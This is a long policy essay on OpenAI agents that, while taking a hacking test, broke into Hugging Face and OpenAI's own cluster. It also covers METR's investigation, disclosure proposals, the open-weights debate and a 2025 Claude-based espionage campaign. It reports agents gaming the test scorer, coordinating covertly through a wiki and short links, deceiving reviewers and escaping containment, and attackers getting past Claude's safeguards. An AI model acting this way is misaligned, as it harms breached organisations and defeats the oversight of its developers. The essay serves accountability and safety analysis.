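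Each ExploitGym task asks an agent to break into a program and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag and fail them for cheating. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test never made this check, so the flags the agents already had would have passed, and the attack did nothing for their scores.

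METR's findings suggest that the tasks led the agents to cheat, so keeping the answers out of reach may not have been enough to reduce the risk. ExploitGym's developers estimate that about 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way, although nobody meant to set impossible tasks. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among the 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. An agent with an impossible task and a very large reasoning budget could pass only by cheating. OpenAI says it is now training its models to recognise broken tasks and stop.

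In its essay, OpenAI repeats part of its earlier account by calling the search for solutions online a "primary driver" of the incident. A few paragraphs later, however, it says that most agents already had the correct flag and carried on because of the scorer. OpenAI drew partly on METR's work for its own report, so it is hard to know how much of this it would have found or published without outsiders. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no remit to check it.

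### An investigation on OpenAI's terms

The main criticism is that OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine. *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a *New York Times* article reprinted by *The Indian Express*, reports that the investigators could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices and had to focus on a single week.

That week did not include what may have been the most serious part of the incident. Between 13 and 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, the agents went back to OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research and is Greenblatt's boss, said the investigation covered a small part of the events and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thinks the break-in at OpenAI matters more for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI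 has fixed the problem. For the break-in, the public relies on OpenAI's account, which the company says outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped to validate.

OpenAI's control over the text also affected the public report. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, and the investigators had to paraphrase others. OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained and used the prototype. It also commented on the draft's emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

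METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and it wrote that it knew a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in again. This affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. Readers can't check those decisions, but METR did publish findings that embarrassed OpenAI and contradicted OpenAI's first explanation, which would be odd if OpenAI had controlled the result.

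The investigation would have had another weakness even without OpenAI's conditions. Three people could not read 1,300 enormous transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes, some of which took the investigators a while to catch. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart. The agents also tended to accept the attackers' point of view. When an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, the agent summarising the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive.

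GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, as about 5 percent of the agents. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but could not rule them out. The attacking agents had also falsified some entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts, although the falsifications METR found were only small, obvious tests. Publishing every transcript would therefore have included some false entries.

METR answers its critics by saying that the arrangement set an "excellent precedent". OpenAI brought outsiders in while its own investigation was still going on, let them question nine of its researchers in some depth, and gave them more data each time they explained what was missing. Few companies had done anything similar after an incident. OpenAI also calls the collaboration an important precedent. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy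 research nonprofit, has a higher standard in mind. She told the *Times* that outsiders can inspect nuclear and aviation systems, even though the companies that make them also care about their intellectual property.

Both assessments can be right. The investigation was much better than a company's unsupported account of itself, but it depended on OpenAI's consent at every step. A company with more to hide could have refused, so this kind of precedent does little to restrain the companies that most need outside scrutiny.

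### What a full investigation would need

METR had described a more ambitious investigation in a proposal published the day before its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to keep systematic records of incidents and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. METR had reported in May 44 incidents at major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

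METR says that to find the root cause of such an incident, investigators need to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. They need either complete transcripts or the agents' environments, as well as interviews with staff. They also need to search the training data with AI tools, for example to see how often similar behaviour occurred in training. For a deeper study, the company would retrain models with parts of the data removed to see which parts caused the problem. All this could take weeks or months.

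At OpenAI, METR's team got most of the transcripts and the interviews. It could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the prototype that carried out most of the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to that model even for its own researchers. OpenAI attributes the behaviour to a training run that contributed to the prototype, in which agents increasingly probed their environments for ways to cheat and were then rewarded for it. OpenAI also believes that the agents' habit of leaving one another messages grew out of training that taught them to work together. METR could not examine how training had produced the behaviour and had no authority to test either explanation.

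Publishing the prototype's weights would have let investigators run the model, but OpenAI could have served the investigation almost as well by letting vetted researchers run it on an isolated computer.

Delangue wanted everyone to have one kind of record, whereas METR wants a few people to see nearly everything. Some questions need many readers, such as whether the agents behaved in ways that three people in a hurry had missed. A wider group could also analyse the transcripts with models from other companies, which are less likely to share GPT-5.6 Sol's blind spots. This wider analysis would be expensive, though. The $100 million Delangue asked for would have paid for about 250 investigations of the same size and cost as METR's.

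### The case against publishing everything

OpenAI has not given a detailed public reason for withholding the transcripts. The most obvious reason is security. The transcripts record how agents used previously unknown flaws to break into several companies' systems, and the agents shared working credentials with one another. Even METR left out the names of outside services not yet publicly linked to the attack. Much of this danger fades once the affected companies have fixed the flaws and replaced the credentials, so security is a better argument for delaying release than for permanent secrecy.

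Some of what the records reveal can't be fixed with a software patch. The agents spent days developing ways to coordinate their work and deceive an automated scorer, and other people could copy these methods or give them to their own agents. For these methods, a general description probably helps defenders nearly as much as the full text. A company that reads METR's report learns that its agents may try to communicate through shared software, and can check for this without seeing every message.

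Trade secrets are the other concern. The transcripts would contain long samples of reasoning from a model that OpenAI never meant to release, and competitors could use them for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Jacobs adds that publication would reveal how OpenAI's systems behave with weakened safeguards, and could set expectations for how companies respond to later incidents. OpenAI may not want that precedent, though others might.

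OpenAI did publish some findings that other developers can use without seeing the 1,300 transcripts. Before the attack, it already had a system that checked models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had not run that system on these tests. When it ran the current version on the old transcripts, it found that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

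OpenAI also left out other details that it could easily have disclosed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had not published the prompt it gave the agents, and that its report contained no code, while Hugging Face's did. METR filled in part of what was missing by reporting that the instructions told each agent to use only the intended flaw and warned that it would fail otherwise. This rules out the possibility that OpenAI had simply told the agents to get the flag by any means.

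### Later disclosures

OpenAI's agents did more outside the company than attack Hugging Face. Between May and June, thousands of them used an old German programming wiki as a message board. They wrote about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names and made backup pages in case moderators deleted them. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI admits to 'wiki incident'* describes how OpenAI knew about this but admitted it publicly only on 5 September, after outsiders had found the posts. The company said neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting misbehaviour that does not look like an ordinary security breach.

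Outsiders also reconstructed part of the July attack. Engineers at the startup Parse, working with five other researchers, found nearly a million shortened web links that the agents had created between 9 and 13 July. The links contained pieces of the agents' work. DT Next's *How OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector* reports that they show the agents trying to use other AI models and to download private messages from Hugging Face's internal chat. It's not clear whether the agents succeeded. OpenAI said the activity was consistent with what it was already investigating. It expected to need months to finish its review and notify everyone affected.

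This weakens the case for keeping all the records closed, since anyone who knew where to look could already collect some of them. It also means an organisation might first learn from a startup's report that OpenAI's agents had been on its website.

In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was preparing to disclose more incidents, none as serious as those already public. He said disclosures were delayed because some cases involve security flaws, so OpenAI gives the affected organisations time to fix them and often leaves it to them to make the case public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). That is normal practice in computer security, but it doesn't explain the silence about the wiki, a public website that the agents were filling with posts.

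Slow and partial disclosure is common. Manifold Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, studied 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents did harmful things that their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from an agent's first action to public disclosure was 70 days. Only 24 percent of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12 percent named the exact model and version. OpenAI was faster than the median in July, taking responsibility twelve days after the first recorded action against Hugging Face. But Manifold could count only incidents that became public, so its figures leave out any that companies kept secret.

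### SAFE and the calls for mandatory reporting

In early August the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group that Nvidia had launched the week before, proposed a voluntary system for sharing such information, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* announced the proposal. Its drafters came from Nvidia, Hugging Face, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and other members. OpenAI had not joined the alliance when it launched.

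The draft described in the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* would have organisations learn from one another's security incidents and near misses in confidence, and turn the lessons into practical guidance for everyone. Hugging Face was helping to design this confidential exchange within two weeks after its chief executive called on OpenAI to show its transcripts to the whole research community. The two proposals are compatible, but SAFE is much closer to what companies are likely to accept. Near misses are especially useful because they are more common than disasters. OpenAI had several in May and June, and no other company could learn from them.

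The proposal takes aviation as a model, and American pilots who report their own mistakes to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System get some protection from penalties. But Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) points out that SAFE has no formal protection for companies that volunteer damaging details. Its backers are counting on the security industry's habit of sharing threat information, and an Nvidia security executive told Axios there had been "very little pushback".

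That confidence may not last. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company's lawyers may now advise it to write down as little as possible, but a voluntary exchange needs companies to keep detailed records.

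Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, wants to require AI companies to report incidents like the one at OpenAI. He believes it was unprecedented but told the *Times* he could not be sure, because reporting is still voluntary. He supports two bipartisan bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would create independent oversight of AI developers and a way to shut down dangerous models.

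Altman said many companies would not report a model that had logged in with a password it found online, or had used a well-known flaw that most sites had already fixed. He meant to show that OpenAI was being unusually thorough, but his remark also strengthens the argument for a law. If he is right, nobody can compare companies' safety by counting the incidents they admit to, and the most honest company will look the most dangerous. A law requiring every company to report such incidents would remove that disadvantage.

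The difficult part is deciding what companies must report. The note of 12 May that started the agents' first message board harmed nobody and involved no breach, so a law that covered only breaches would have missed it. But requiring companies to report every such note might produce more reports than a regulator could handle. One possible answer is to require quick public notice of attacks on other organisations, and confidential reports of agents that get round their restrictions without hurting anyone.

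### The evaluators inside OpenAI

On 12 September, Altman promised that OpenAI would let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, as Anthropic had already promised to do. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase. It said they would get "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, including source code, training data and copies of models saved during training. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had accepted independent assessments of its safety controls.

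Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will examine whether training rewarded models for working covertly against their developers, whether models have tried to do so in tests or in internal use, and whether OpenAI would notice if they did. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of some of OpenAI's safety tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

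These terms improve on METR's in August in one respect. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and the model that attacked Hugging Face was one of these.

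Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on Substack, welcomed the agreements and the choice of evaluators, but concluded that the agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. The projects are short, the evaluators can't use OpenAI's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin called METR's part "extremely narrow", but thought the four projects were a reasonable first step.

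Judging by the published terms, the critics are right about access, because the evaluators mostly cannot follow a worrying remark to a colleague in another team, as an employee could. OpenAI describes this as a first phase and plans broader work with Transluce in early 2027, so whether it has broken its promise depends on what it does next.

Three former OpenAI safety researchers see it as a retreat. According to Mowshowitz, they had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI said it fired them for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. Altman declined to discuss their cases but said OpenAI expects confidentiality when it works with outside testers. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary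 after Altman's public commitment. Even if the firings were justified, they give other employees a reason to tell evaluators less.

METR had also asked to examine OpenAI's internal incidents and gave the Hugging Face attack as an example, but the agreed first phase covers a training run instead. In August, METR could study the July attack but not the training behind it. In November, it gained access to training data from a run chosen for its size. It still has no agreement to trace the attack to its cause.

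## The industry letter for open weights and Anthropic's reply

On 24 July, three days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a group of technology companies defended open weights in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). On 27 July, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply to the letter. They all argued about weights, although the attack had mostly raised questions about containment and disclosure.

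### What prompted the letter

The companies were also worried about Washington's response to Chinese competition. In mid-July the Chinese company Moonshot presented Kimi K3, an open-weight model that nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the price. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, this set off the industry's campaign. The Trump administration suspected Chinese companies of improving their models by distillation from American ones. Scott Bessent, a member of Trump's cabinet, wrote on X that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported. Listing a Chinese developer would in effect prevent Americans from using its models without a licence. Axios' *The call for U.S. open sourced players* (2026) reports that Silicon Valley entrepreneurs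 and investors were already resisting a ban because they feared it would give Anthropic and OpenAI more power.

The letter followed within days. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with organising it and counts 235 companies among the signatories. Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, later wrote that he had coauthored it. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, although Platformer notes that OpenAI had reportedly lobbied for restrictions on Chinese open models. Anthropic did not sign.

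### What the signatories argue

Most of the letter is about economics. The signatories write that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, and let companies use cheap models for routine work. They add that customers keep control of their data and don't get locked into one supplier. These arguments have little to do with safety, though they may be good reasons to want open models.

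The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". A developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But the signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that openness lets many researchers look for flaws and develop safeguards, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

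The letter never mentions the attack on Hugging Face, but its warning that closed models can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect" reads like a reference to it. If so, the warning fits the incident badly, because OpenAI's model carried out the breach and Hugging Face, an outsider, detected it first. Outsiders couldn't see OpenAI's weeks of internal warnings, but published weights would not have revealed those.

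The signatories ask the government to fund computing power and shared research tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They defend distillation as a common technique and want narrow legal remedies for unlawful copying.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

The alliance had 27 founding members, according to Help Net Security's *Tech giants form alliance to put open AI in cyber defenders’ hands* (2026). By 11 August it had more than 120 organisations. It bases its case openly on the attack. In the launch statement, *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, Nvidia recounts how closed tools blocked Hugging Face's analysis of its logs and how Hugging Face completed it with an open-weight model. Nvidia concludes that defenders need "open, frontier agentic systems".

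The incident supports giving defenders a capable model they can run themselves. It is much weaker evidence that they need a "frontier" model, because Hugging Face did the work with GLM-5.2 when open models were still months behind the best closed ones.

Nvidia concedes that people can strip the safeguards from open models and use them for attacks, but says that these risks "are not unique to open systems". That is true of misuse in general, but only the developer of a closed model can suspend an attacker's account. Nvidia proposes combining openness with strong safeguards, evaluation and rapid repair. Rapid repair is the weak part, because a developer cannot repair copies that other people hold.

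The alliance does not oppose closed models. Nvidia writes that the world needs both open and closed models, and that security depends on the whole system around a model, including its permissions, logs and harness (the software that connects the model to tools). Many of the members' contributions concern that system. For example, Hewlett Packard Enterprise offers a way to verify an agent's identity, and IBM and Red Hat offer digitally signed patches. A company that uses only closed models could adopt these too.

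The alliance's SAFE proposal for sharing incident reports also covers more than weights. Under the draft, as Axios describes it, a member whose AI system gets into someone else's computers without permission would notify the victim as soon as possible, report to SAFE in confidence within four business days, and publish a preliminary account within 30 days "when appropriate". The draft also rules out the excuse that the system believed its target was simulated, which might have applied to OpenAI's agents.

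The Linux Foundation intends the rules to apply equally to open and proprietary systems, but they will work differently for each. A company that serves a closed model can keep records of what its customers' agents do. With an open-weight model, usually only the person running it has those records, and that person will not file a report if they are using the model to commit a crime.

Platformer calls the alliance mostly a lobbying effort, and the launch statement does end with a request that policymakers treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". The draft reporting rules are useful whatever the motive for them.

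### Amodei's reply

In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei responds to accusations that the company wanted a ban on open weights to protect its business. He writes that Anthropic has never advocated a ban. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, at least for some uses, strengthen competition. He also opposes barring American businesses from using Chinese models because, he says, legitimate American businesses are not the ones likely to misuse them.

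His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for conquest or repression. This has little to do with publishing weights, since the most dangerous model might be one that a company secretly trains for the Chinese army. He therefore wants the United States to keep advanced chips from China and stop industrial-scale distillation. He and the signatories both favour targeted laws against distillation, but he calls for a crackdown, while they mostly warn against going too far. David Sacks called Anthropic hypocritical for training on other people's work without permission while objecting when competitors train on its outputs. Sacks may be right about fairness, but whether distillation helps China catch up is a separate question.

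Amodei's second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open weights may be riskier here, for much the same reasons the signatories concede. He proposes mandatory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

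The same test would affect open and closed developers differently. If it shows that a model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus, a closed developer can block such requests, watch for attempts to get around the block, and still sell the model for other uses. An open developer has to remove the ability from the model or keep the weights private. For the most capable models, mandatory testing could therefore work much like a ban on releasing weights, even though Amodei opposes banning open weights "as a category". That may be the right outcome if the danger is real, but it helps explain why supporters of open weights are wary.

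The signatories also favour rigorous evaluation, but they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". They and Amodei want something similar if a laboratory result counts as a demonstration. But if somebody has to be hurt first, the restriction will come after the weights are public, a problem NTIA acknowledged in its own 2024 plan.

The Hugging Face attack bears directly on Amodei's proposal, though he doesn't discuss it in his argument. The agents escaped during a test of dangerous capabilities, and Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A law that required more tests like these would have to set standards for containing them. The testing would also have to be global to be effective, according to Amodei, who hopes China would join at least in preventing AI-assisted biological weapons,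 since it would be in danger too.

He also disputes that open weights spread power widely. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) summarises a post in which he argued that AI tends to concentrate power because performance depends on resources, and that open weights shift power to whoever has the most chips. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects open weights to make everyone equal, but a customer who can move the same model between cloud providers still has more independence than one who depends on a single developer.

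### Who gains from broad access

The sharpest disagreement is over whether open weights favour attackers or defenders. Amodei rejects the idea that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. The signatories were a little more careful than his reply suggests. They wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, though they stated without qualification that open models broaden defensive capability.

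His example is biology, where he worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years. Even Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines, was slow compared with a software patch. A vaccine has to be tested and manufactured, and then people have to agree to take it. Defenders could have the same model as the attackers and still lose, because it speeds up only part of their work.

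This fits Shevlane and Dafoe's view that publication helps defenders most when a remedy exists and spreads easily. Neither the open letter nor Nvidia's launch statement mentions biology. The companies argue from computer security, where defenders can often patch a flaw, and Amodei argues from biology, where they usually can't, so neither side's best example refutes the other's. Amodei's example is also a prediction. He offers no evidence that an existing open model could do what he describes, and he would leave that question to testing.

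### Five claims that evidence can test

Much of the dispute depends on five factual claims.

1. Monitoring a closed model catches misuse. Platformer points out that a closed developer can suspend attackers or report them to the police. To judge how much this helps, one would need to know how early developers catch attackers and how many they miss, and the second number is hard to get. The July attack did not involve a malicious customer, but it did show that monitoring has to be switched on, since OpenAI was not running its own system on those tests.

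2. Vetted access serves defenders well enough. The evidence here would be how quickly developers approve applicants, whom they turn away, and whether approved users still meet refusals. IT Brew's *What the latest alliance for open source AI means for cybersecurity* notes that Nvidia, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation belong both to the alliance and to Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic shares a restricted model. They evidently want open tools as well. But large organisations with good connections are a poor guide to how a small hospital would fare.

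3. Developers can make open weights safe, or at least test them in advance. Amodei mentions promising work by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules. On the other side, Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* describes "abliterated" models, open models from which other people have removed the tendency to refuse, many of them available on Hugging Face. A developer can test for this by removing the safeguards itself before release. The harder question is whether its results still hold a year later, when outsiders have better methods for altering the model.

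4. Restriction buys useful time. Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones, according to Tom's Hardware. If that gap holds, withholding an American model's weights delays public access to similar abilities by about four months. Software companies could patch many flaws in that time, but nobody could prepare for a new pandemic. Amodei's chip controls are an attempt to lengthen the gap.

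5. Openness advances safety research. The signatories compare open weights to open-source software, but the comparison is loose. A programmer can read source code, find a faulty line and fix it. Nobody can read weights in this way, so researchers have to learn what a model does by experiment. The best evidence would be safety discoveries that needed downloadable weights and that researchers could not have made with supervised access to a closed model.

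Whether these claims hold can depend on the danger. Vetted access might serve defenders well in biology, which has relatively few specialised laboratories, but badly in computer security, where almost every organisation has something to defend.

### The commercial interests

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* points out that a company's business is a fairly good guide to its position on open weights. Nvidia sells chips, and every additional model creates demand for them. It also backs OpenAI and Anthropic, but it has particular reasons to oppose Amodei's proposals. His chip controls would reduce its sales in China, and restrictions on open models could reduce the value of Hugging Face, which it agreed to buy in September at about 86 times annual revenue. Estrada (2026) writes in Fortune that the price reflects Hugging Face's position at the centre of open-source AI more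 than its present business. Nvidia told investors that government restrictions might hurt its own business and the Hugging Face platform, according to TechRadar's *'The planets aligned': Nvidia confirms $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*.

The purchase is also in tension with the letter's warnings about concentrated power. *It's Official* (Lilly, 2026) reports that Delangue turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia last year and has called the concentration of power the biggest risk in AI. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that the US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI. Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every developer and would not require Nvidia's chips. Onmanorama's *Nvidia CEO and co-founder Jensen Huang steps down* (2026) reports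 that he stepped down on 12 November. Nvidia does not expect to complete the purchase until the first half of 2027, so his successors will have to keep the promise.

OpenAI and Anthropic have just as much at stake. They sell access to closed models, both are preparing to go public, and open models are undercutting their prices. Both have warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), and Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed the open letter, argued in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that the laboratories would have little reason to lobby against open weights unless they saw a serious competitor.

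These interests don't settle the argument, because every side has them. Interests can also follow from beliefs. Someone who thinks openness makes AI safer is more likely to run a repository of open models, and someone who fears AI is more likely to found a company devoted to safety. According to Exame (2026), Delangue said in November that he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI close to zero. A person who believed that would probably favour open models regardless of who was buying his company. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, who worries about the big laboratories' power, told Tom's Hardware that many of their views on safety are "very genuinely held".

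A company with an interest in the debate has a reason to exaggerate and to choose evidence that suits it, so it makes sense to check its claims. For example, Nvidia's account of the Hugging Face attack was right about who analysed the logs and exaggerated only in crediting the open model with containment. Dismissing the account because Nvidia sells chips would have meant rejecting the accurate part too.

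Readers can also give more weight to statements that go against a company's interest. The open letter's signatories admit that nobody can recall released weights, and Amodei opposes a ban that he acknowledges would protect American AI companies from competition. Even these statements don't deserve complete trust, because a company can gain goodwill by conceding a point that does it little harm.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

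On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a different kind of appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 when Willison wrote about it on 2 August. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

They take no position on open weights. They worry that companies may be close to automating AI research, after which progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. Each company and country, they write, is under pressure not to slow down alone, much as Bostrom feared. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they want the means to slow down later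 and are not asking for a slowdown now.

The statement doesn't mention the Hugging Face attack, but one signatory, Dawn Song of Meta, cited ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they escaped, as evidence that agents can now find and exploit real software flaws. Sam Altman connected the attack to slowing AI development, saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to adapt (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Delangue had concluded from the same attack that more people should have access to AI.

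A person can hold both views. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter* reports that staff of Microsoft, Meta and Mistral signed the appeal. All three companies had signed the letter for open weights. But the employees leave a practical conflict unresolved. If the leading laboratories slow down, those behind them get time to catch up, and any that then publish their weights put the same abilities beyond anyone's control. An agreement to slow down would probably have to cover open-weight developers too, including Chinese ones. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the timing of such calls was "very suspicious" when Chinese models were undercutting American ones, though she thinks the companies' worries about safety are also real.

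The employees' companies have since taken up the idea. In July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. Later that month ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) described the three companies' plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they intended to set it up without government oversight. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected industry-wide coordination and said each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. Von Thun fears that the companies will form "a safety cartel". The three companies behind the authority mostly sell closed models,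 so it is worth watching whether its standards ever delay one of their releases.

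## The 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude

Developers of closed models argue that they can detect and stop misuse. Anthropic had to do this in September 2025, when it discovered that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using its model Claude to break into companies and government agencies. The group chose Claude's targets, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face ten months later without anyone telling them to.

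### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November, says the company detected the operation in mid-September. The attackers had got past Claude's safeguards, but their sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long it ran before anyone noticed.

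The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that at least 30 organisations were breached, which counts every target as a victim.

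The attackers used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write software and run commands. A person entered a target, and Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote attack code, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of this work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each intrusion, for example to approve the use of stolen passwords. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

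The estimate covers the running of the attacks, not the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people had built the software that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part of the system. He thought the operation would have needed a team of about ten people without Claude. Claude also invented some of its results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check what it gave them.

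Anthropic first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second during the attack. The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second", which is far slower but still too fast for a person.

After detecting the campaign, Anthropic spent ten days working out its extent. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It then expanded its detection systems to look for similar activity.

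### What the monitoring achieved

Anthropic could do all this because Claude ran on its own computers. If the group had used a downloaded model, the victims would have had to discover the intrusions themselves or hear about them from someone other than the developer.

Anthropic stopped the campaign only after some of the intrusions had succeeded. At one technology company, Claude had created a hidden account that the attackers could use to return. Anthropic also saw evidence that the group had handed its access to other teams. Banning the group's Claude accounts could not close back doors in victims' networks, so warning the victims may have done more good than the bans. Anthropic doesn't say whether the group came back with new accounts or switched to another model.

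A year later, Anthropic was still slow to catch some attackers. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, found that the 2025 group's way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. One French-speaking activist got into at least 14 of 42 organisations connected with European politics. For a month the activist used Claude through stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software call the model. As a result, Anthropic's records pointed to the keys' rightful owners, and the attacker's requests were mixed in with theirs.

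Monitoring worked better against some propaganda campaigns. Anthropic removed an account behind about 70 fake news sites before they had built a real audience. It found another operation, which spread Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic, only after a tip from outside investigators, although its own records were useful in that case.

Anthropic has since tried to act sooner. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes safeguards on the company's most capable models that block some requests as they arrive, such as attempts to develop ransomware. Defenders whose work the safeguards would block can apply for trusted access.

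Earlier blocking also stops more legitimate work. In July 2026, safeguards on Claude and other models hindered Hugging Face's investigators, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Anthropic's own investigators, by contrast, had used Claude extensively to analyse the 2025 campaign.

### LeCun's charge

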